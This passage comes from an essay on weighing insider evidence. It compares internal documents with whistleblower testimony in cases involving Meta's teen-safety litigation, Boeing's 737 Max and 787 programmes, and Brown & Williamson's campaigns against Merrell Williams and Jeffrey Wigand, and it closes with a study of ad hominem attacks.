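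The insiders' statistics need the same scrutiny as Facebook's slides. Sattizahn told the Senate that 44 per cent of VR users had reported harm in the past three weeks. That total includes both rudeness, reported by 39 per cent, and physical sexual advances, reported by 14 per cent. He also cited a survey in which 9 per cent of users of Marketplace, Facebook's section for second-hand goods, reported a bad experience in the past month. He multiplied that share by about a billion shoppers to get 90 million people a month, which is valid only if the respondents resembled the other shoppers. His statement gives no sample sizes.

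### What courts had done with such records by late 2026

In 2025, the attorney general of Washington, DC was asking a court to rule that attorney-client privilege didn't cover papers Meta had handed over and then demanded back. Two days after the researchers testified, he submitted the hearing transcript because they had described how Meta changed its use of that privilege after Haugen's leak, according to MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025).

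New Mexico argued to a jury that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with its internal research. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 teenage users a month. The jury instead counted 37,500 users and two violations for each, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The jury did not explain its decision in court, but it evidently agreed that Meta had misled people and disagreed with the state about how many. Meta said it would appeal.

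After a second trial, held without a jury, the judge issued the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) in August, citing many of Meta's internal documents. In a June 2019 study of inappropriate contact with children, Meta's staff wrote that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Haugen can't have supplied the 2022 presentation, because she had left the year before. The judge cites it as a defence exhibit, and both sides could submit documents, so the complaint about a curated selection is much weaker there than it was against Haugen.

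These documents vary in strength. The judge also quotes an employee's chat message attributing 80 per cent of improper connections between adults and minors to a feature called People You May Know. The message is good evidence that someone at Meta believed this in October 2020, but it is a poor source for the percentage itself. The judge relied mainly on a psychiatrist's testimony and advisories from the US Surgeon General, rather than Meta's surveys, to show that heavy social media use contributes to poor mental health among young people.

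A larger case, which 29 states brought against Meta in 2023, ended without a verdict. It grew out of an investigation by several state attorneys general that followed the *Journal*'s 2021 reports. All five states that had received Haugen's documents helped lead the investigation. At the trial, which opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, the states accused Meta of hiding its research. According to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026), the court heard of one document describing teenagers as "hooked".

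About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also agreed to cap the time children can spend on its apps each day and to limit features that encourage social comparison, such as counts of "likes". A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial is expensive and embarrassing, so the payment is only moderate evidence that the states were right. Meta settled before Zuckerberg could testify, and the jury never decided what the documents proved.

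## Boeing's internal messages and Boeing's witnesses

Boeing itself gave investigators the internal messages that embarrassed it, whereas Facebook's documents were taken out by an employee, Frances Haugen. Several Boeing employees also came forward as witnesses, some with documents and others relying mainly on what they had seen. Boeing is therefore a good case for comparing documents with testimony.

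Most of the messages concern the 737 Max, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. A Max flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the aircraft. Both times, a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushes the nose down when the plane seems to be pitched up too steeply. Most Max pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to let it leave MCAS out of the manuals and to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the Max after a computer course, with no simulator time.

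### How the messages came out

In November 2016, after a simulator session, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, sent instant messages to a colleague, Patrik Gustavsson. The messages became public on 18 October 2019. Forkner's job was to check that simulators behaved like the plane and to advise the FAA on what pilots needed to learn. He didn't test-fly aircraft. According to AIN's *Boeing Blasts Release of Messages about Max Sim Session* (2019), he described MCAS as "running rampant" in the simulator, about four months before the FAA certified the Max. He added that he had basically lied to the regulators, "unknowingly".

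A company that hands over its own records can still choose which authority sees them first. In a statement that day, Boeing (2019) said it had given the document to "the appropriate investigating authority" earlier in the year. It had told the Department of Transportation only the day before the statement, and the House transportation committee on the day itself. *Chair DeFazio Blasts Boeing about Newly-Revealed Messages* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2019) reports that Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, complained that Boeing had apparently had the messages for several months.

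Boeing gave the FAA a second batch of messages on 23 December 2019, the day it ousted its chief executive. In *Boeing Discloses ‘Very Disturbing’ Messages on Max to FAA*, Levin (2019) quotes a congressional aide as saying that at least some came from the same pilot. Boeing published this batch on 9 January 2020. The writers were mainly technical pilots and simulator staff, who complained about the Max and its simulators and mocked managers, regulators and airlines.

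Boeing apologised to the FAA, Congress, its customers and the flying public on the day the messages were published. In the full statement, carried in World Airline News' *Boeing statement on employee messages provided to U.S. Congress and FAA* (2020), the company called the messages "completely unacceptable" and promised disciplinary action. It also presented the handover as its own initiative, but at the time Boeing was under criminal investigation and the House committee was repeatedly requesting records.

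The messages had less effect on the aircraft than on Boeing's reputation. The FAA said they pointed to no safety risks that it hadn't already identified (Johnsson and Beene, 2020, *Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys*). Two days before the messages were published, Boeing dropped its long opposition to simulator training and recommended it for every Max pilot. The *New York Times* reported that the change followed recent tests in which pilots used the wrong emergency procedures. That would have been reason enough, though Boeing may have expected the messages to make its old position look terrible.

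### Jokes, emails and engineering notes

In the most famous message, one employee told another that clowns designed the aircraft and monkeys supervised them. The Los Angeles Times' *Internal Boeing messages say 737 Max was ‘designed by clowns’* (2020) dates the message to 2016, but Tempo's *Boeing Releases Internal Messages on 737 MAX* (2020) dates it to April 2017. Tempo also reports that the two employees had been discussing problems with the flight management computer, which is separate from MCAS. Someone who read only the joke after the two crashes could easily have mistaken it for a warning about MCAS, the software that caused them.

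Another message is just as easy to misread. In February 2018 an employee asked a colleague whether he would put his family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained in a Max simulator, and both said no. They were discussing a simulator near London with 180 reported discrepancies, but a reader who misses the word "simulator" may think they meant the plane. Boeing replied that the simulators had been new at the time and that regulators had since qualified them more than twenty times. This is relevant to a complaint about simulators, but it doesn't explain why Boeing's staff thought managers were rushing the work.

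The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) distinguishes the pilots' late-night bravado from more sober emails about cost and schedule. In one 2018 email, an employee complained that the programme leaders' messages were all about meeting the schedule, not about quality. An email like this is better evidence than an insult because it describes something specific that colleagues could confirm or deny.

Some of Forkner's emails are even stronger evidence, because sending them was part of the conduct that critics objected to. In March 2017 he told a colleague that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. In June he wrote to an airline that its pilots had no reason to use a Max simulator. The airline received that email as Boeing's advice, so it doesn't matter whether he was joking or showing off to friends. He also talked Lion Air out of simulator training,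 and privately called the airline's staff idiots for asking.

The records that bear most directly on the crashes appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator. The pilot had found the result "catastrophic", a term that in aviation usually means the loss of the aircraft. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and later told the committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA. A June 2013 email summarising a meeting included a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new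 function might lead to more certification work and training.

Engineers wrote these documents for colleagues who would rely on them, which is a good reason to trust them. They show that people at Boeing knew of the danger, but not which senior people did. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the Max programme, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he didn't know about the ten-second result, or that the system relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

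### The trial of Mark Forkner

In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Forkner for fraud. He was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged over the crashes. The judge dismissed two of the six counts, which alleged fraud involving aircraft "parts", because MCAS didn't meet the legal definition of a part. Four counts of wire fraud remained, each carrying up to 20 years in prison.

The prosecution's case began in March 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to operate at low speeds as well as high ones. Forkner had been telling the FAA that MCAS worked only far outside normal flight and that the manuals could omit it. On the prosecution's reading, the simulator session in November showed him that this was no longer true. The word "unknowingly" cleared him of lying before that evening, but the prosecution held that he knew from then on. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737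 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he then withheld the change, and the FAA group that sets training requirements deleted MCAS from the report it published in July 2017. The prosecution therefore treated the message as evidence of when the fraud began, not as a confession to a fraud he had already committed.

Forkner's lawyers said he had been reacting to a faulty simulator. Their only witness, the Boeing test pilot Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had reported a malfunction at the time. St. Germain had tested the simulator and got the fault fixed. He said MCAS could not have activated in the flight condition Forkner was simulating. The defence also produced an engineering document that Boeing kept sending to Forkner's group without adding the low-speed change. The defence argued that Forkner saw something strange, exclaimed about it to a friend, reported it as a glitch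 and thought no more of it, and that he learned of the real change only after the Lion Air crash.

Forkner would have been just as surprised to see MCAS operate at low speed whether the simulator was reproducing the new design or malfunctioning, so his message does little to show which explanation is right. It is evidence of what he thought that evening, but the charge depended on what he believed in the following months.

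To show that, prosecutors called David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, who testified that Forkner telephoned him after the session and that he confirmed the change to Forkner. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), by Forkner's lawyers at Gerger Hennessy Martin, summarises the evidence of Forkner's knowledge under two headings, "The Chat" and "The Phone Call". It points out that no email, text or memo recorded the call. People often make calls without writing them up, so the missing record is only weak evidence against Loffing. But nothing else supported his account, and the defence had documents that supported its case.

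On 23 March 2022, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found Forkner not guilty. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a *Seattle Times* account carried by AviationPros, suggests that jurors doubted whether he knew of the change. The jurors gave no reasons. Forkner did not testify, and according to the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram*, the judge told jurors not to hold his silence against him.

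The acquittal doesn't prove that the defence's reading was right. A juror who thought it 70 per cent likely that Forkner knew would still have had to acquit him. Boeing relayed the simulator explanation on Forkner's behalf in a statement carried in World Airline News' *Boeing reacts to the Mark Forkner instant message* (2019), but it also said there that the simulator's software included low-speed MCAS. The software could have contained the new design and still malfunctioned, in which case Forkner may have come across the truth because of a fault.

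Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manuals on 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the redesign. The timing looks suspicious, but the House committee's staff found no evidence showing whether anyone had told him about the redesign. Boeing also maintained that it had briefed the FAA on the low-speed version several times and that FAA staff had watched it in flight tests. If so, one part of the agency had the information while the group Forkner dealt with did not.

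Boeing had taken the opposite position from the jury in January 2021, when it settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreeing to pay a fine of about $244 million, along with compensation. A company can have good commercial reasons to make such an admission, particularly one that blames two mid-level employees and clears its senior managers.

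### Ed Pierson and the 737 factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the Max. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, to warn that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass established procedures. Thirty-eight unfinished planes stood outside. Pierson wrote that for the first time in his life he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, and he asked Campbell to stop the production line until workers had caught up.

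Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that he didn't want people coming to work tired. The two met on 18 July. Pierson later testified that when he said the military would halt operations in such circumstances, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson's testimony is the only evidence for that quotation. The meeting and its subject are much better established, because Pierson emailed Campbell the following day to repeat his concerns and thank him for his time. Pierson took early retirement in August.

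Pierson wrote the June email more than four months before the Lion Air crash, so he can't have shaped it to fit the disaster. Campbell's reply proves that a senior manager received the warning. The email contains only Pierson's view of the factory, but the *Seattle Times* partly corroborated it in September 2018, when it reported that the plant was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule and quoted a worker who described "total chaos".

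Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee in October 2019 that Pierson had raised some good concerns. He said the company had added quality checks and had sent Pierson information about problems it had already dealt with. Pierson denied receiving any. Muilenburg conceded that Boeing had not reduced the production rate in response.

The FAA was slow to investigate Pierson's concerns. He and his lawyers wrote to the agency three times after the second crash, but it interviewed him only after members of Congress from both parties pressed its head at a hearing in December 2019. By March 2020 it had also interviewed more than a dozen employees at Renton. Pierson had suggested that production mistakes might have contributed to the crashes. The House committee's report is sympathetic to him but states that there was no evidence that the production problems he identified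 had contributed to either crash. His emails are good evidence that the factory was under strain and that managers knew it, but they can't establish what caused the crashes.

Some later findings make Pierson's description of the factory more plausible. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Max in flight, and the FAA sent about 35 staff to audit production at Renton and at a supplier. They recorded 97 alleged violations by Boeing, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). In Boeing's own survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff that May, only 47 per cent agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. Both findings, however, describe the factory nearly six years later, after Boeing had lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic.

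### John Barnett and the 787 plant

John Barnett worked for Boeing for about three decades, finally as a quality manager at the factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, that assembles the 787 Dreamliner. He complained to regulators in 2017, the year he left, and told his story to the *New York Times* and the BBC in 2019. The *Times* had also reviewed hundreds of pages of internal emails, company documents and federal records about the plant. Barnett made several claims, which had different outcomes.

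He said that workers under pressure had taken defective parts from scrap bins and fitted them to aircraft. A 2017 FAA review found that the plant had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and the agency ordered Boeing to fix the problem. The finding confirms that the parts went missing but not that anyone installed them. Boeing said it had resolved the FAA's findings.

Barnett also said he had found metal slivers, left over from fastening the floor, above flight control wiring, where they might cause a short circuit. The FAA required Boeing to remove the slivers before delivering planes, and inspectors later found them in several planes that Boeing had certified as clean. The dispute was mostly about how much the slivers mattered, and Boeing maintained that they didn't threaten flight safety.

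Barnett's most alarming claim was that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen units in one set of tests had failed. Boeing acknowledged finding some faulty bottles in 2017, but said it had removed them before they reached any aircraft. Barnett also alleged that Boeing hadn't dealt with the problem. The FAA couldn't substantiate that allegation because Boeing had told it that work was under way.

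In March 2024 Barnett died in Charleston, where he was giving evidence in a lawsuit accusing Boeing of retaliating against him. The police concluded that he had killed himself. Nobody can question him about the scrap bins, but the FAA's finding about the missing parts doesn't depend on his memory or honesty.

### Sam Salehpour and the gaps in the fuselage

In April 2024, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, publicly claimed that the company was using too much force to join sections of the 787's fuselage. The sections never fit together perfectly, so workers fill the gaps with thin spacers called shims before fastening the sections together. Salehpour said that forcing gaps closed when they should have been filled would put lasting stress on the joint. *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787* (Rose, 2024) reports that he warned these shortcuts could eventually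 cause the fuselage to break apart in mid-flight, and that the FAA was already investigating.

Salehpour told a Senate subcommittee that Boeing's own measurements supported him. Boeing's engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the company's figures, telling reporters that the fasteners' pull left gaps no larger than five thousandths of an inch 99 per cent of the time (Fortune, 2024). The two sides may have been measuring different things, or the same joints at different stages of assembly. An independent engineer with the raw measurements could probably find out which, and that check would be much better evidence than Salehpour's sincerity or Boeing's confidence.

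Boeing called the charge false. It said that a test airframe had gone through 165,000 simulated flights without fatigue in its composite structure, and that inspections of planes up to 12 years old had found none either. This is serious evidence, but the test counts against Salehpour's claim only if the gaps in that airframe were as bad as the ones he described. The inspections are reassuring about how the planes have held up so far, but his warning was that they would wear out too early. Boeing also dismissed his claim to have seen workers jumping on pieces of another model, the 777, to line them up. That claim rests on eyewitness testimony, so the obvious way to check it would be to ask other people who were on the factory floor.

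The former Boeing engineer John Hart-Smith defended the 787, even though managers had sidelined him for warning the company that the plane's design was an expensive mistake. He told The Daily Herald that he felt some kinship with Salehpour. Because he had little reason to do Boeing a favour, his opinion is more credible than a spokesman's.

The FAA does not appear to have published a verdict on Salehpour's claims by late 2026, but it has acted on a similar problem in another part of the aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), issued in August, orders repeated inspections of certain 787s where the wings meet the body. Boeing had discovered that gaps there might exceed its limits and that the force used to close them could cause fatigue cracks. The FAA calls this an unsafe condition that could eventually lead to the loss of an aircraft. The order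 covers 17 planes registered in the United States. Boeing told FlightGlobal that it had corrected the cause and that the fleet could continue normal operations.

The directive describes nearly the same mechanism as Salehpour did, so it is now harder to dismiss him as someone who misunderstood how such joints work. But it concerns a different joint and doesn't mention him. It singles out plates and fittings, whereas Boeing's assurances about fatigue concerned the composite panels. The directive makes it modestly more likely that he was right about the fuselage.

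### Comparing the messages with the witnesses

Boeing apologised for the messages on the day it published them, whereas Pierson waited months for the FAA to interview him and Boeing rejected Salehpour's charge outright. These responses alone don't show that only records are effective.

Timing explains part of the difference. When Pierson wrote to Campbell, no Max had crashed. By the time the pilots' messages appeared, 346 people had died and Boeing was redesigning MCAS. Many readers were therefore already inclined to believe the company had put its schedule before safety. The same messages would probably have persuaded far fewer people before the crashes.

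Boeing also had much less to lose by acknowledging the messages than by accepting Salehpour's claim. It could apologise for its employees' language, discipline a few of them and still insist that the simulators worked. If it had accepted Salehpour's claim, it might have had to inspect or repair more than a thousand aircraft. Boeing's quick apology is therefore poor evidence that the messages were more accurate than his claim.

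Among the witnesses, Pierson had dated emails, and documents supported parts of Barnett's account. Forkner's trial depended on a genuine message that neither side could interpret without testimony. Most of the claims that outsiders settled were ones an inspector could check on the factory floor, such as whether parts were missing or slivers lay near the wiring. Loffing's phone call and Campbell's remark about profit left nothing to inspect, so people still have to decide whom to believe about them.

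## How companies discredit insiders

A company trying to discredit an insider usually attacks whatever listeners are relying on. If the car-seat engineer only describes the crash tests from memory, listeners are relying on her, so the company can weaken the charge by arguing that she lies, wants revenge, doesn't understand crash tests, never saw one or has forgotten what happened. If she produces the email in which her manager wrote "B7 again, park it", calling her a liar achieves much less, because she didn't write it. The company would do better to argue that she stole the email, misread it or left out other emails.

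Any of these accusations may be fair. American investigators were right to check Curveball's employment record, which helped expose him. The table lists what each accusation would show if true and how a listener could check it.

| Accusation | What it would show if true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Character: she is dishonest | Her word alone deserves less trust | Find the court file or other original source, and ask whether the conduct involved deceit |
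| Motive: she wants money or revenge | She has a reason to invent or exaggerate | Find out whether she made the claim before the quarrel or the payment |
| Competence: she misunderstood | She may have seen the events but drawn the wrong conclusion | Ask an independent expert, and read her appraisals from before the dispute |
| Access: she wasn't in a position to know | She is guessing or repeating others | Ask how she knows each thing, and check calendars and staff lists |
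| Memory: it was too long ago | An honest account may contain mistakes | Compare it with notes from the time and with other witnesses |
| Origin: she stole the records, or they are legally privileged | She may have broken a law or a contract | Ask whether the company calls the records false or wants them back |
| Completeness: she chose the worst ones | The records may be untypical | Ask for the missing ones, and look for records from other sources |
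| Meaning: she has misread them | The words may support only a milder claim | Ask the author and recipients, and read the surrounding messages |

The company often holds the evidence needed for these tests, including the engineer's appraisals and old emails. Its accusation deserves more weight if it releases that evidence, as Facebook could have done when it complained of "a curated selection".

*Fighting Back* (Shepard, 1996) describes companies that attacked how journalists had obtained information instead of disputing the story. Its main example is Brown & Williamson (B&W), then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States. B&W faced two insiders at about the same time. Merrell Williams had copied its papers, while Jeffrey Wigand mostly described what he had seen and heard there.

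### Merrell Williams and the copied papers

Williams worked as a paralegal for a Louisville law firm that defended Brown & Williamson against smokers' lawsuits, and he secretly copied documents from the firm's files. Judge Silberman (1995) recounts in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams* that about a year after leaving, Williams told the firm about the copies and handed over a box of them. He also threatened to seek damages for illness he blamed on smoking and for the distress of reading the papers. The firm sued him in September 1993, and a Kentucky court ordered him to surrender anything he still had and barred him from disclosing what he had learned.

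In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a medical professor and anti-smoking campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of about 4,000 pages. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who encourages children to smoke. Members of Congress and several newspapers also received copies. In one of the documents, a July 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. In April 1994, the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had testified to Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

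B&W fought the papers mainly by arguing that they were stolen property. Its lawyers inspected them at the UCSF library in February 1995 and demanded them back. "That resolved any questions we had about the authenticity of the materials," Glantz told Weiner (1996), in *The Cigarette Papers*. The demand covered the whole collection, so in principle someone could still have slipped in a false page, but B&W was well placed to find one because, according to Weiner, nothing was missing from its own files.

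Courts repeatedly refused to help B&W recover or trace the papers. B&W had subpoenaed two members of Congress for their copies, but in June 1994 federal judge Harold Greene (1994) quashed the subpoenas in *Maddox v. Williams*. He warned that if courts accepted the "stolen goods" argument, any company hiding a danger could turn attention from the danger to the documents. His ruling rested on the narrower ground that the Constitution protects members of Congress from outside questioning about their legislative work. He expressed no opinion on whether B&W could win damages from Williams. An appeals court upheld the result in August 1995 but distanced itself from some of his views.

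A Virginia judge also quashed a subpoena to the newspaper *USA Today*, according to RCFP's *Judge quashes tobacco company subpoena* (1994). In California, B&W sued the university to have the papers removed from its library. According to *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*, a San Francisco court ruled on 25 May 1995 that the public should have access to them, an appeals court refused on 23 June to block the release, and the state's Supreme Court rejected B&W's appeal on 29 June. The library then put the papers online. A B&W spokesman complained that anyone could now steal documents and "launder" them through the library, and Weiner, who admired the university's stand, found this "hard to argue with". None of these rulings decided whether Williams had acted lawfully.

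B&W also argued that many of the papers were privileged, meaning that the law protected them as confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. The industry's best case is *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* (McDermott, 2002), written by a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds, another tobacco company. McDermott points out that no court can make a privileged document confidential again once thousands of people have read it. Clients who expect this may tell their lawyers less. That is a real harm, but it has no bearing on whether the documents are accurate. If anything, privilege is a reason to trust them, because people tend to be franker with their own lawyers than with the public.

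A claim of privilege can also be wrong. Glantz and his colleagues found that Brown & Williamson had sent its most damaging research to its legal department, where lawyers claimed it was privileged. A judge can test such a claim by reading the documents in private, and must reject it if the client was using the lawyers to further a crime or fraud.

In a later Minnesota case, tobacco companies claimed privilege for more than 200,000 documents. A court-appointed examiner sampled 834 of them and rejected the privilege claims for four of the 14 categories. McDermott objects that Philip Morris had about a minute to defend each of its sampled documents, and that the judge knowingly released some documents that were properly privileged. His criticism seems fair, so a document's release in that case doesn't prove that its author was taking part in a fraud.

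Williams had chosen which papers to copy, so readers had good reason to ask what he had left out. Glantz's team also used papers from Congress and from a former officer of B&W's parent company, British American Tobacco, according to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the introduction to their five articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Glantz, who was not a neutral judge, told PBS that internal papers from Philip Morris were "completely consistent" with B&W's.

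Forcing the companies to disclose documents was a better check. The Minnesota case alone made the industry produce more than 30 million pages. Nobody needed to rely on Williams's selection by 2006, when, according to UCSF's *Litigation Documents*, the main tobacco companies lost a federal racketeering case over misleading the public for years about the hazards of smoking.

People could still argue about what particular papers meant. B&W could fairly have answered that a lawyer's opinion doesn't settle a question of pharmacology, or that Sandefur might never have read a memo from 1963, but neither answer would change what the company's top lawyer had believed.

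Williams was easy to attack. McDermott accuses him of trying to extort money from B&W, and adds that lawyers suing the industry later gave Williams a job, co-signed a loan for his car, lent him money for a house and helped him buy a boat. If the public had had only his memory of the papers, this would have badly damaged his credibility. But B&W had already recognised the papers as its own, and Williams couldn't have written a memo for its general counsel in 1963.

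### Jeffrey Wigand and the dossier

Wigand joined B&W in January 1989 and ran its research department, earning about $300,000 a year, until the company fired him in March 1993. In August 1995 he gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS didn't broadcast it at first, because its managers feared that B&W would sue the network for interfering with his confidentiality agreement. In November he gave sworn testimony for Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. The *Wall Street Journal* published extracts from the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February. Senator Frank Lautenberg (1996), in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*, put the transcript into the Congressional Record.

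Wigand said B&W's executives knew their business was delivering nicotine. He accused the company's lawyers of removing talk of a safer cigarette from the minutes of a scientific meeting. He also said Sandefur had kept coumarin, a flavouring that causes tumours in mice, in a pipe tobacco to protect its sales.

B&W sued Wigand for breaking his confidentiality agreement. Such a lawsuit can suggest that the insider is telling the truth, because a secret must be real for someone to reveal it. A demand for the return of stolen papers suggests that they are real for the same reason. The inference is weak in Wigand's case because, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996), the agreement was so strict that he could break it by discussing anything about the company.

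B&W's side also hired investigators to look into Wigand's life. Time's *Tobacco Blues* reports that two private detectives went to the home of an old colleague, Carl Alfarano, and told his wife they wanted help with a "personality sketch". The investigation produced a 500-page dossier with headings such as "Unlawful Activity", "Lies on Wigand's Résumés" and "Mental Illness". It even listed a letter in which Wigand returned an allegedly damaged knife to the manufacturer. John Scanlon, a public-relations consultant, passed the accusations to journalists.

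In late January 1996, B&W's side gave the dossier to the *Journal*. Brenner writes that nobody at B&W had checked it. On 1 February, the *Journal* reported that many of the serious allegations rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence" and that some were "demonstrably untrue", including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. B&W's lawyer Gordon Smith replied that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies and that the *Journal* had ignored scores of Wigand's lies.

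The *Journal* had help from both sides. An investigator working for Wigand's lawyers spent seven hours going through the charges with its reporter. This is a reason for some caution where the *Journal* found only that the evidence was thin. It matters much less for the guilty plea, which anyone could check in court records.

Some of the accusations had a basis. A Louisville television station reported that court records showed a shoplifting charge against Wigand, though he had no conviction. His wife accused him of hitting her during a quarrel in 1994, and he gave a different account. Domestic violence is serious, but it has no bearing on whether B&W left coumarin in its tobacco.

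The dossier's most relevant charge was that Wigand had contradicted himself under oath about whether tobacco companies could make cigarettes less likely to start fires. He explained that he had first testified while still bound by a severance agreement with B&W, and that he had later studied internal papers on the subject. Learning something new is a good reason to change testimony, but the severance agreement is less reassuring because it suggests that money might have affected what he said. A listener could compare the two statements with when he saw the papers.

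The dossier omitted B&W's own favourable records of Wigand. He received good appraisals for his first three years, and after his dismissal the personnel director wrote a letter praising his "high level of technical knowledge and expertise". Smith answered that Wigand's lawyer had negotiated the letter, which makes it poor evidence. The early appraisals are better evidence because managers wrote them before the dispute. His appraisals turned bad in the fourth year, when he was quarrelling with Sandefur. The bad appraisals could reflect retaliation, the difficult manner that Brenner describes, or quite possibly both.

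Smith also argued that CBS had a stake in Wigand's credibility because it had paid him $12,000. The network had hired him to analyse Philip Morris papers, and said he refused to discuss B&W until more than a year later. It had also agreed to cover his costs if B&W sued him. Years afterwards, a foundation was paying him $125,000 a year while he testified as an unpaid witness, according to the West Virginia Record's *'Insider' Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*. That salary is a reasonable subject for cross-examination about his later testimony, but it can't easily explain what he said in 1995, when he was earning $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher, a tenth of his old salary.

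### What could be checked without trusting Wigand

Wigand's specific claims were easier to test than his character. He said that B&W used ammonia to help smokers absorb nicotine faster. *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* (Freedman, 1995) described two internal B&W reports on the practice in October 1995, a month before Wigand's deposition. Wigand could have repeated what he read there, but he had already been helping the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigate the industry. PBS reports that by the end of the summer of 1994 he had helped the agency obtain thousands of pages, so part of his value was in leading it to records.

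B&W's documents also confirmed that the company had used coumarin in its Sir Walter Raleigh pipe tobacco until at least 1992. The company did not dispute using the flavouring, but told CBS that it had since removed it and insisted that it had never endangered smokers. Wigand said he had sent Sandefur a memo objecting to coumarin. If a court obtained that memo from B&W's files, it would be strong evidence of what Sandefur knew.

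The dispute over the minutes was harder to resolve. Wigand said that Kendrick Wells, a B&W lawyer, had cut them drastically. Wells denied altering them and testified that the company's then chief executive had asked Wigand to produce the revised version. A British scientist, Ray Thornton, had taken the original minutes, and Wigand had circulated copies to senior managers. Comparing an original with the short version would show the cuts, though perhaps not who ordered them.

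Nobody could check Wigand's accounts of his private conversations with Sandefur in this way. He quoted Sandefur as saying, "I don't want to hear any more discussion about a safer cigarette." Lawyers for B&W and Sandefur called these accounts absolutely false. Listeners had only the two men's word, so Wigand's honesty mattered a great deal.

Wigand's statement that B&W had known for decades partly repeated Williams's papers rather than corroborating them. He joined the company 25 years after the 1963 memo, and says he learned of its parent company's earlier health research, under names such as "Ariel" and "Hippo", only when he read the papers.

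The papers had already supported five medical articles in July 1995, before Wigand's name became public. But they were mostly old scientific and legal documents. According to PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, Wigand could "bring industry documents to life". He could describe how managers behaved in the early 1990s and explain the chemistry to people who had never worked in a cigarette laboratory.

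### Whether personal attacks change what people believe

Scanlon's campaign failed with the *Journal*, which investigated his client's accusations one by one. Most people who hear an insider called a liar don't check the accusation. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues tested how much such attacks lower belief in a claim when nobody checks them, in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018).

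The first experiment had 439 American college students, and the second had 199 adults from 39 states. Everyone read a series of scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The topics were invented or unfamiliar, so that people wouldn't already have opinions about them. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Six of the claims came with an extra sentence that criticised the research, the researcher or both. Participants rated every claim on a six-point scale. The table shows the average loss of support in points, compared with the average rating for the same claim without criticism.

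| Added criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a specific flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

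The first four criticisms did not differ reliably in their effect, so telling people that a company had paid the scientist hurt the claim about as much as telling them the study had no control group. The last two criticisms had no reliable effect.

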